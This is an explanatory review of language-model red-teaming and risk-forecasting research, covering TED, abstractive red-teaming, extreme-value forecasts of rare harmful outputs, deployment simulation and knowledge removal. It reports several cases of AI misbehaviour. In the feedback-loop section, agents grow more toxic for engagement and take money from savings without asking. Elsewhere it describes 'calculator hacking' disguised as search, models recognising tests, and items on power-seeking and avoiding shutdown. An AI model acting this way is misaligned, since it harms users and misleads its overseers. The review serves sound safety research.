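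The comparisons form a thesaurus for the model, with each pair of words marked as similar, dissimilar or neither. For Meta's Llama 3 8B, a pair counted as similar if the cosine was at least 0.98 and dissimilar if it was below −0.5. A second thesaurus records whether people would expect one word to bring the other quality with it. TED then looks for two kinds of clash:

- **Unexpected side effect:** the words are similar for the model, but people don't expect them to go together, as with "enthusiastic" and "dishonest".
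- **Inadequate update:** people expect the words to go together, but they are dissimilar for the model. For example, a request for a "thorough" report might not make it more detailed.

A clash is only a prediction, so the researchers tested it on new prompts. In one test, called steering, Llama 3 wrote articles, letters and reports with and without the chosen word. In another, it edited its own answers to ethical questions. GPT-4 then judged which version had more of the unexpected quality. For the baseline, the researchers used pairs that people didn't expect to go together, without consulting the model's thesaurus. The table shows how many predicted side effects appeared more than 90% of the time.

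| Test on Llama 3 8B | Source of expectations | TED | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steering | GPT-4 | 40.0% | 6.7% |
| Steering | People | 56.7% | 10.0% |
| Editing | GPT-4 | 23.3% | 0% |
| Editing | People | 56.7% | 6.7% |

The paper's introduction attributes the 23% and 0% figures to steering, but the detailed results show they come from editing. TED was much worse at finding inadequate updates. When it used people's expectations, it flagged only two for Llama 3 in the editing test and three in the steering test, and none reached 90%.

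Steering Llama 3 to be "enthusiastic" made its writing more "dishonest" 97% of the time. In one case, an excited article about the James Webb Space Telescope claimed that the telescope had found water vapour on Mars, a major breakthrough in the search for extraterrestrial life. The 97% figure comes from a judge comparing two texts, so it doesn't show how many of the enthusiastic articles contained falsehoods. The prompts also told the model to be "maximally" enthusiastic, which probably exaggerated the effect.

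The results depend heavily on GPT-4's judgement, and some of its verdicts are questionable. It rated a comic article about the return of "Grandpa's farming techniques" as more hateful than a plain one, and found harm in a joke about a toaster that watches its owner. Jones and colleagues compared GPT-4 with human judges on 200 examples, each labelled by three people. GPT-4 agreed with the majority 84% of the time, and 97% of the time when all three agreed. It also reported fewer successes than the people did. These results are reassuring, but the examples covered only two pairs of words, so we can't tell from them how well GPT-4 recognises dishonesty, hatred and dozens of other qualities.

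The human thesaurus also relies on a small group, ten workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, who labelled 1,260 pairs. Three workers labelled each pair, and TED used a label only if all three agreed. This removed many doubtful cases, but the instructions also told workers to mark a change as unexpected if it made the text worse, so "unexpected" partly meant "undesirable". For example, few people would be surprised that an attempt at humour turned out offensive, although a developer would still want to know.

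If the results hold up, the fix could be as simple as replacing "enthusiastic" with "energetic" in an instruction. Side effects matter more when a developer trains a model on answers that the model itself has edited, because they could then become part of its normal behaviour. Like ARCA, TED needs access to the model's weights.

### Searching through kinds of request

TED can only test words that someone has put on its list. In *Abstractive Red-Teaming of Language Model Character*, Rahn, Qi and colleagues (2026) searched a much larger space, the kinds of request that people make of chatbots. Jones is the last author. They looked for categories of ordinary request that often lead a model to break a rule about its character, such as "The assistant should not be sexist." Each category is a short description, such as requests in Chinese that ask about family roles.

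The search relies on three specially trained models. One proposes categories and another writes realistic requests that fit them, both based on 1.4 million real requests from public collections. The third is a reward model, which gives a score r(x, y) for how badly a response y to a request x breaks the rule. A category's score is the average over 16 requests:

R(c) = (1/16) Σᵢ r(xᵢ, yᵢ).

Rahn and colleagues tried two ways to raise this score. In Category-Level RL (CRL), they used reinforcement learning to train the first model to propose higher-scoring categories. They did not train the request-writing model, so that the requests would stay natural. In Query-Category Iteration (QCI), they instead kept the five worst exchanges found so far and asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet what the requests had in common. They then tried requests that shared some of those features, along with some random ones,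 and repeated the process. This resembles MultiMon's second step, except that each description guides the next round of search.

Both methods beat random sampling in every comparison, with 102,400 requests to the tested model in each run. For GPT-4.1 Mini and the rule against encouraging illegal behaviour, the best category averaged −1.63 with random sampling, 2.40 with CRL and 2.13 with QCI. These numbers have no natural unit, but differences between them do have a meaning. The reward model learned from pairs of exchanges in which an AI judge had picked the worse one, and under the standard formula for such training,

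P(a is worse than b) = 1 / (1 + e^(r(b) − r(a))).

If two exchanges differ by 4 points, the judge should pick the higher-scoring one as worse about 98% of the time. The judge was GPT-4.1 Mini, which was also one of the seven models tested, and its preferences may not match a person's.

The comparison also allowed requests that openly asked for bad behaviour. In one run, CRL's best category was requests that told the model to be rude and aggressive and included Spanish swear words. The comparison's scores therefore show that the search is efficient, but not how efficiently it finds innocent requests that go wrong. To find more surprising failures, Rahn and colleagues added a filter that gave the lowest possible score to requests that openly asked for bad behaviour.

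With the filter, the search found, for example, that GPT-4.1 Mini often recommended improvised blades and homemade alcohol when users asked for prison survival items. Claude Opus 4.1 responded to requests for "grey market" car businesses, which are unofficial but legal, by suggesting staged accidents and forged vehicle histories. When asked in Chinese for a timeline of the distant future, Llama 3.1 8B predicted that AI would rule humanity.

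Other cases are less convincing. Claude Sonnet 4 broke the rule against claiming a life history when it recalled childhood holidays in a chatty essay about the Spring Festival, but writing in the first person was a reasonable way to answer the user's request. Llama wrote sexist advertisements when users asked for authentic 1950s attitudes. A rule about character needs to make some allowance for fiction and imitation, but the reward model apparently made little allowance for either.

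Describing failures as categories also lets researchers test which features of a prompt matter. When asked in Russian for a set number of bad things about Paris, based on tourists' experiences, Claude 3.5 Haiku tended to complain about "aggressive migrants", and it portrayed migrants as a problem in about 29% of responses. The rate fell when the researchers changed the language, the city, the group whose experiences the model was told to use, or the request for a set number of points. In a summary of the work, Rahn and colleagues suggested that training on separate batches of data may teach models accidental links between such features and certain kinds of answer.

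The most reliable categories were often very specific, and some of CRL's had ten or more features. Removing features makes a category cover more requests, but the failure then occurs less often within it. To decide which category matters most, a developer therefore also needs to know how often people make each kind of request. Rahn and colleagues proposed using the categories to revise a model's rules or create new training data, but left those experiments for future work.

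## Predicting failures that appear in wide use, and later work at Anthropic

Some failures appear only after a model's release. The model's own actions may change the prompts it later receives, or so many people may use it that a very unlikely response eventually occurs. Jones studied the first problem at Berkeley and the second at Anthropic.

### Failures that build up over time

Reward hacking means doing well on a stated goal in a way that defeats its purpose. It is best known as a problem in training, where a model's parameters change to raise its score. *Feedback Loops With Language Models Drive In-Context Reward Hacking* (Pan, Jones, Jagadeesan and Steinhardt, 2024) described a version that happens without any training. A model acts, the action changes something in the world, and the result appears in the model's next prompt. Each round lets the model pursue its goal more effectively,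 but the side effects can grow too.

In Pan and colleagues' main example, an agent writes Twitter posts to attract engagement. It reads its earlier posts and makes the next ones more controversial, which increases both engagement and toxicity. They called this output refinement, because the model keeps improving a piece of text. In policy refinement, the model changes its plan instead. For example, an agent that gets an error when paying a bill because the account is short of money might take the money from the user's savings without asking.

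A test with fixed prompts misses this because the prompt for the fifth post doesn't exist until the model has written the first four. The first post and the first attempt to pay the bill may both be harmless. Pan and colleagues therefore recommended testing over more rounds of feedback.

### From a small test to a forecast

In the 2025 forecasting paper, Jones and colleagues wanted to use a test in which nothing went wrong to predict failures at a larger scale, for example from 1,000 queries to 100,000. Sampling one response per query is not enough to do this, because a query that fails once in 1,000 tries will usually look as safe as one that fails once in a billion. They instead used each query's elicitation probability, p, which is the chance that one sampled response shows the unwanted behaviour.

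Small but real probabilities of this kind are common. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave 313 undisguised harmful requests to Llama 3.1 8B. With greedy decoding, the model gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of them. When the researchers sampled 10,000 answers to each request, 74.0% of the requests produced at least one harmful answer.

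Jones and colleagues forecast three quantities for n queries:

- **Worst-query risk** is the highest elicitation probability among them.
- **Behaviour frequency** is the share of queries whose elicitation probability is above some threshold, such as 50%.
- **Aggregate risk** is the chance of at least one failure when the model answers each query once, or 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ).

Aggregate risk can be high even if every query looks safe. If each of 10,000 queries has a 0.01% chance of eliciting a harmful output, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%.

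All three depend heavily on the riskiest queries, which a small test may not include. To estimate how risky they are, Jones and colleagues converted each elicitation probability into a score,

ψ = −log(−log p),

which rises with p. They took the ten highest scores in the test and fitted a straight line between each score and the logarithm of the share of queries above it. If S(ψ) is that share, the line is

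log S(ψ) = aψ + b,

where a is negative because fewer queries have higher scores. Now let Q(n) be the score that one query in n exceeds. The share above it is 1/n, so

−log n = aQ(n) + b

and therefore

Q(n) = −(log n + b) / a.

(The paper prints log n − b in the last step, which is a slip in the sign.) Converting the score back into a probability gives

−log p = e^(b/a) × n^(1/a).

Each tenfold increase in n thus multiplies −log p by the same number, which is less than one. Suppose the riskiest query in 100 has an elicitation probability of 0.01%, and the riskiest in 1,000 has 0.1%. With natural logarithms, −log p falls from 9.21 to 6.91, a drop of a quarter. The forecast assumes that it keeps falling by a quarter:

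| Number of queries | −log p | Highest elicitation probability |
|---|---|---|
| 100 (measured) | 9.21 | 0.01% |
| 1,000 (measured) | 6.91 | 0.1% |
| 10,000 (forecast) | 5.18 | 0.6% |
| 100,000 (forecast) | 3.89 | 2% |

The double logarithm keeps the probability below 100%, since −log p gets closer to zero without reaching it. Multiplying the probability by ten for every tenfold increase in queries would give 10% at 100,000 queries and an impossible 100% at a million. The same line gives the behaviour frequency. About one query in 100,000 has an elicitation probability above 2%, and about one in 100 billion has one above 50%.

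Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with extremes such as floods and record temperatures, gives a reason to expect a straight line. Under fairly general conditions, the highest of many random values follows one of three types of distribution. For one of these, the Gumbel distribution, the logarithm of the share above a high value falls in a nearly straight line as that value rises. Jones and colleagues had no proof that their scores belonged to this type, but argued by analogy with the regular way language models improve during training, since drawing more queries and keeping the worst is also a kind of optimisation.

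### How accurate the forecasts were

The main tests used requests for dangerous information about 19 chemical and biological substances. A version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet trained to be helpful without the usual refusals wrote 100,000 queries about each substance. Jones and colleagues split the queries into small evaluation sets and larger simulated deployments, and tested four Claude models. For comparison, they made forecasts with a log-normal fit, which uses the average and spread of all the scores instead of focusing on the highest ones.

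In forecasts from 900 queries to 90,000, the predicted worst-query risk was within a factor of ten of the true risk 86% of the time, compared with 72% over a wider range of test and deployment sizes. The next table gives average errors in powers of ten, so an error of 1 means a forecast was wrong by a factor of ten.

| Misuse forecast | Jones's method | Log-normal fit |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-query risk | 1.7 | 2.4 |
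| Behaviour frequency | 0.8 | 3.7 |
| Aggregate risk, from 1,000 queries | 1.3 | 2.5 |

An average error of 1.7 powers of ten is large for a method that is usually within a factor of ten. If the 72% covers the same forecasts, the other 28% must have been off by an average of at least 3.5 powers of ten, or more than a thousandfold. A developer making one forecast wouldn't know whether it was among that 28%. Larger tests helped, and averaging forecasts from many evaluation sets halved the error for behaviour frequency.

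A forecast that is too low gives false reassurance. Jones's method underestimated the worst-query risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the log-normal fit.

These tests mostly measured the probability of one specific sentence or keyword, which researchers can compute from a single run of the model. But a model can give the same dangerous information in many different words. In a smaller test on Claude 3.5 Haiku, the researchers sampled at least 100 full responses to each of 10,000 queries and checked for a keyword anywhere in the text. The forecasts were right 75% of the time about whether at least one query would have an elicitation probability above 50%. Checking for a keyword is still only a rough test of whether an answer would be useful to someone.

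Jones and colleagues also tested for misaligned choices. They wrote 100,000 system prompts, the standing instructions that a company gives a model, for assistants with various jobs and personalities. Claude 3.5 Sonnet then answered multiple-choice questions about seeking power, avoiding shutdown and copying itself elsewhere. Their forecasts of the worst-query risk were off by an average of 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.12 for the log-normal fit. The errors rose to 0.14 and 0.18 when no prompt in the evaluation set had made the misaligned answer the likelier one. The method's advantage was therefore much smaller in the cases where a developer most needs a forecast. The questions were synthetic, and some of the misaligned choices were mild. In one example, creating new policies counted as power-seeking, while analysing existing ones did not.

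A more practical use of the method is deciding how to spend a red-teaming budget. A tester might have to choose between many queries from a cheaper model and fewer from a better one. The forecasts picked the better option in 63% of 223 cases, while always making the more common choice would have been right in 54%. They did better when the decision mattered more, and were right in 79% of cases where the two results differed by more than a factor of 100.

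### Rare kinds of query

None of the forecasts went beyond three powers of ten, because checking them against billions of queries would have cost too much. Going from 1,000 queries to a billion means extending the line by six powers of ten. Jones and colleagues thought their method could do this, but a line that stays straight over three powers of ten is limited evidence that it will stay straight over the next three.

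The test and deployment queries also came from the same source, so the experiments didn't cover changes in how people use a model. They didn't include an adversary who learns from failed attempts, either. Jones and colleagues acknowledged both limits and suggested updating the forecast during deployment, when developers can see real queries and check whether the line still fits.

In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) identified a problem that can arise even if the source of queries stays the same. Suppose one query in 10,000 is unusually dangerous. A test of 1,000 queries will probably contain none of these, but a deployment of a million will contain about 100. The line is then fitted only to ordinary queries, and the forecast may be far too low. Fitting the line more carefully can't help if the ordinary queries carry no information about the dangerous ones.

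Schwarzer and Niekum checked this on real prompts marked as toxic in WildChat, a public collection of chats. They based the score on the probability that a model would begin its response with an offensive word. For all eleven models they tested, the forecast underestimated the worst case. In one example, it was too low by a factor of about 60, although the deployment set was only about eight times as large as the test set. They chose that example to show a large error, but the consistent underestimation is worrying because Jones's own experiments had mostly produced overestimates.

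They solved this by changing the model. They repeatedly split a set of prompts into a small test and a larger deployment, made the forecast, and trained the model to reduce the error. In a game where the model had to keep a password secret, this cut the squared forecast error about 60-fold, while ordinary safety training on the same prompts cut it less than sixfold. The method needs safeguards because a model can also become more predictable by getting worse. In one version without safeguards, the forecast improved while the highest chance of revealing the password rose from about 11% to over 50%. On the toxic prompts, a gentler form of training reduced the error about threefold. The trained models had at most 8 billion parameters, so the approach remains untested on the largest systems.

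### Measuring rare failures directly

Extrapolation is one of several ways to estimate a rare failure. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, tried to measure the probability that a random prompt would make a model produce a particular token with greedy decoding. Their most successful methods used importance sampling, which draws prompts from a distribution q that makes the rare token more common, then corrects for the change. If the original distribution is r, each prompt x that produces the token counts as

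r(x) / q(x)

instead of 1. A prompt that is 1,000 times more common under q than it should be therefore counts as a thousandth of a case.

Wu and Hilton used models with only one, two or four layers, and prompts made of independently chosen tokens. This let them run over 4 billion prompts per test to find the true probabilities, which ranged from one in 100,000 to one in a billion. Their estimation methods were limited to about 65,000 runs. Jones and colleagues studied more realistic behaviour in much larger models, but could check their forecasts only up to about 100,000 queries.

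Importance sampling generally beat Wu and Hilton's other approach, which fitted a distribution to the model's internal activity and extended it to rare cases. They stayed interested in that approach because importance sampling, like ARCA, works only if its search finds examples of the failure.

Angell and colleagues applied importance sampling to the responses instead of the prompts. They altered the model's internal activity so that it gave harmful answers more often, then corrected for the alteration. Their estimates matched those from ordinary sampling but required 10 to 20 times fewer responses. This also makes Jones's forecasts more practical, since repeated sampling was their main computational burden. Jones and colleagues had suggested importance sampling as a way to reduce it. Angell and colleagues used their estimates to forecast the risk of new queries with extreme value theory.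 They also found that harmless-looking changes in wording could shift a request's risk by several powers of ten, so testing only one version of each request may be misleading. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) likewise proposes using more precise probabilities for individual queries in Jones's forecasts.

These methods need access to the model's probabilities or internal activity. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, needed only its responses. They split a rare event into a series of more common ones. For example, a one-in-a-million event could be split into six steps that each have a one-in-ten chance. At each step, they drew new prompts from near the worst ones so far. With as few as 200 prompts, they estimated how often models including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 would write extremely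 long responses. Because a mathematical rule generated the prompts from another model's vocabulary, the results can be used to compare models on equal terms, but they don't show how often real users would see the problem.

### Forecasts before a release

OpenAI has brought a related kind of forecast into its release process. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes taking recent conversations, removing the old model's last answer and having the new model write a replacement. Another model checks the new answers for unwanted behaviour, and the share of answers that show it becomes the forecast. OpenAI reported that the results had already informed its deployment decisions. There is no clear public record of a company basing a release decision on Jones's method.

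The two methods cover failures of different frequencies. OpenAI counts failures that occur in the simulation and can't measure any rarer than about one in 200,000 messages. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) gives the full results and cites Jones's work as one possible approach to these rarer failures.

Williams and colleagues checked the simulation against real use for more common failures, a check Jones's experiments lacked. They forecast the rates of 20 kinds of misbehaviour for GPT-5.4, then compared the forecasts with conversations after its release. They revised the forecasts after the release, but before looking at the outcomes. Across several GPT-5 models, the median error was a factor of 1.5. The largest error for GPT-5.4 concerned "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while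 appearing to search. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses, and the true rate was 35.2, about 21 times the forecast. Most of the largest errors came from differences between the simulation and the real system, which OpenAI expects to reduce.

Overall, the simulation predicted GPT-5.4's behaviour about as well as assuming it would match the previous model's, because many rates barely changed. For rates that changed by at least half, the simulation came closer in 8 of 11 cases. It also reduced a problem with tools like Petri, which is that models can recognise the tests. GPT-5.2 classified 5.1% of simulated conversations as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations and nearly all traditional tests.

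The simulation usually replaces only one response, so it could miss the feedback loops that Pan and colleagues described. Williams and colleagues found no meaningful improvement when they simulated more turns of ordinary chat, but that finding may not apply to an agent that acts on its own results for days.

### Removing knowledge from a model

Jones's later publications, as listed on dblp, go beyond finding and forecasting failures. Several that he co-wrote examine how people might get around models' safeguards or corrupt their training data. He also co-advised a project on preventing one kind of failure altogether. A model that knows how to make a weapon but nearly always refuses to explain it still has a small elicitation probability, so someone who asks enough times may get an explanation. Repeated attempts would be much less useful if the model never had the knowledge.

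Developers can try to remove dangerous material from the training data, but labelling billions of documents accurately is expensive, and useful facts often appear alongside harmful ones. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, let the model learn the material but confined it to a small set of parameters that they could later delete. Their method, Selective Gradient Masking (SGTM), improves on an earlier technique called gradient routing. It treats three groups of training text differently:

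1. When text is labelled as unwanted, training changes only the removable parameters.
2. When text is labelled as safe, the removable parameters are switched off, so the rest of the model learns to work without them.
3. When the label is uncertain, training proceeds normally.

After training, the researchers set the removable parameters to zero.

The method has an advantage over filtering for the third group. Once the removable parameters have begun to specialise, unlabelled text on the same subject mostly changes them too. Shilov and colleagues tested this by removing Spanish from a model trained on children's stories in English and Spanish. They left 20% of the Spanish text unlabelled, about 144 million tokens. After they deleted the removable parameters, the model was about as good at Spanish as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens, less than 1% of the unlabelled amount.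 The proportion that leaked into the rest of the model fell as they increased the model's size from 8 million to 64 million parameters.

They then tried to remove knowledge of biology from a model with 254 million parameters trained on Wikipedia. A classifier had assigned each article a single main topic, so biology also appeared in articles labelled as medicine, chemistry and other subjects. One filter removed only the biology articles, and a stricter one also removed articles on the related subjects. At any level of general knowledge, SGTM left the model worse at biology than either filter did. It also kept more knowledge of the related subjects than the strict filter. SGTM needed about 5% or 6% more computation than ordinary training to reach the same general performance.

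Someone with access to the model's parameters could try to teach it biology again. This took 350 training steps with SGTM, 325 and 350 with the two filters, and 50 with RMU, a method that suppresses knowledge after training. SGTM was therefore about as resistant to retraining as filtering, and its main benefit was a better balance between what the model lost and what it kept.

Spanish and general biology are also much easier to study than weapons knowledge. The models were too small for meaningful tests of dangerous abilities, so Shilov and colleagues instead measured how well the models predicted text. Even if a deletion succeeded, a user could still supply the missing information in a prompt. But a developer could keep both versions of a model from a single training run, and give the complete one to trusted researchers who need the knowledge for medicine or defence against biological weapons.
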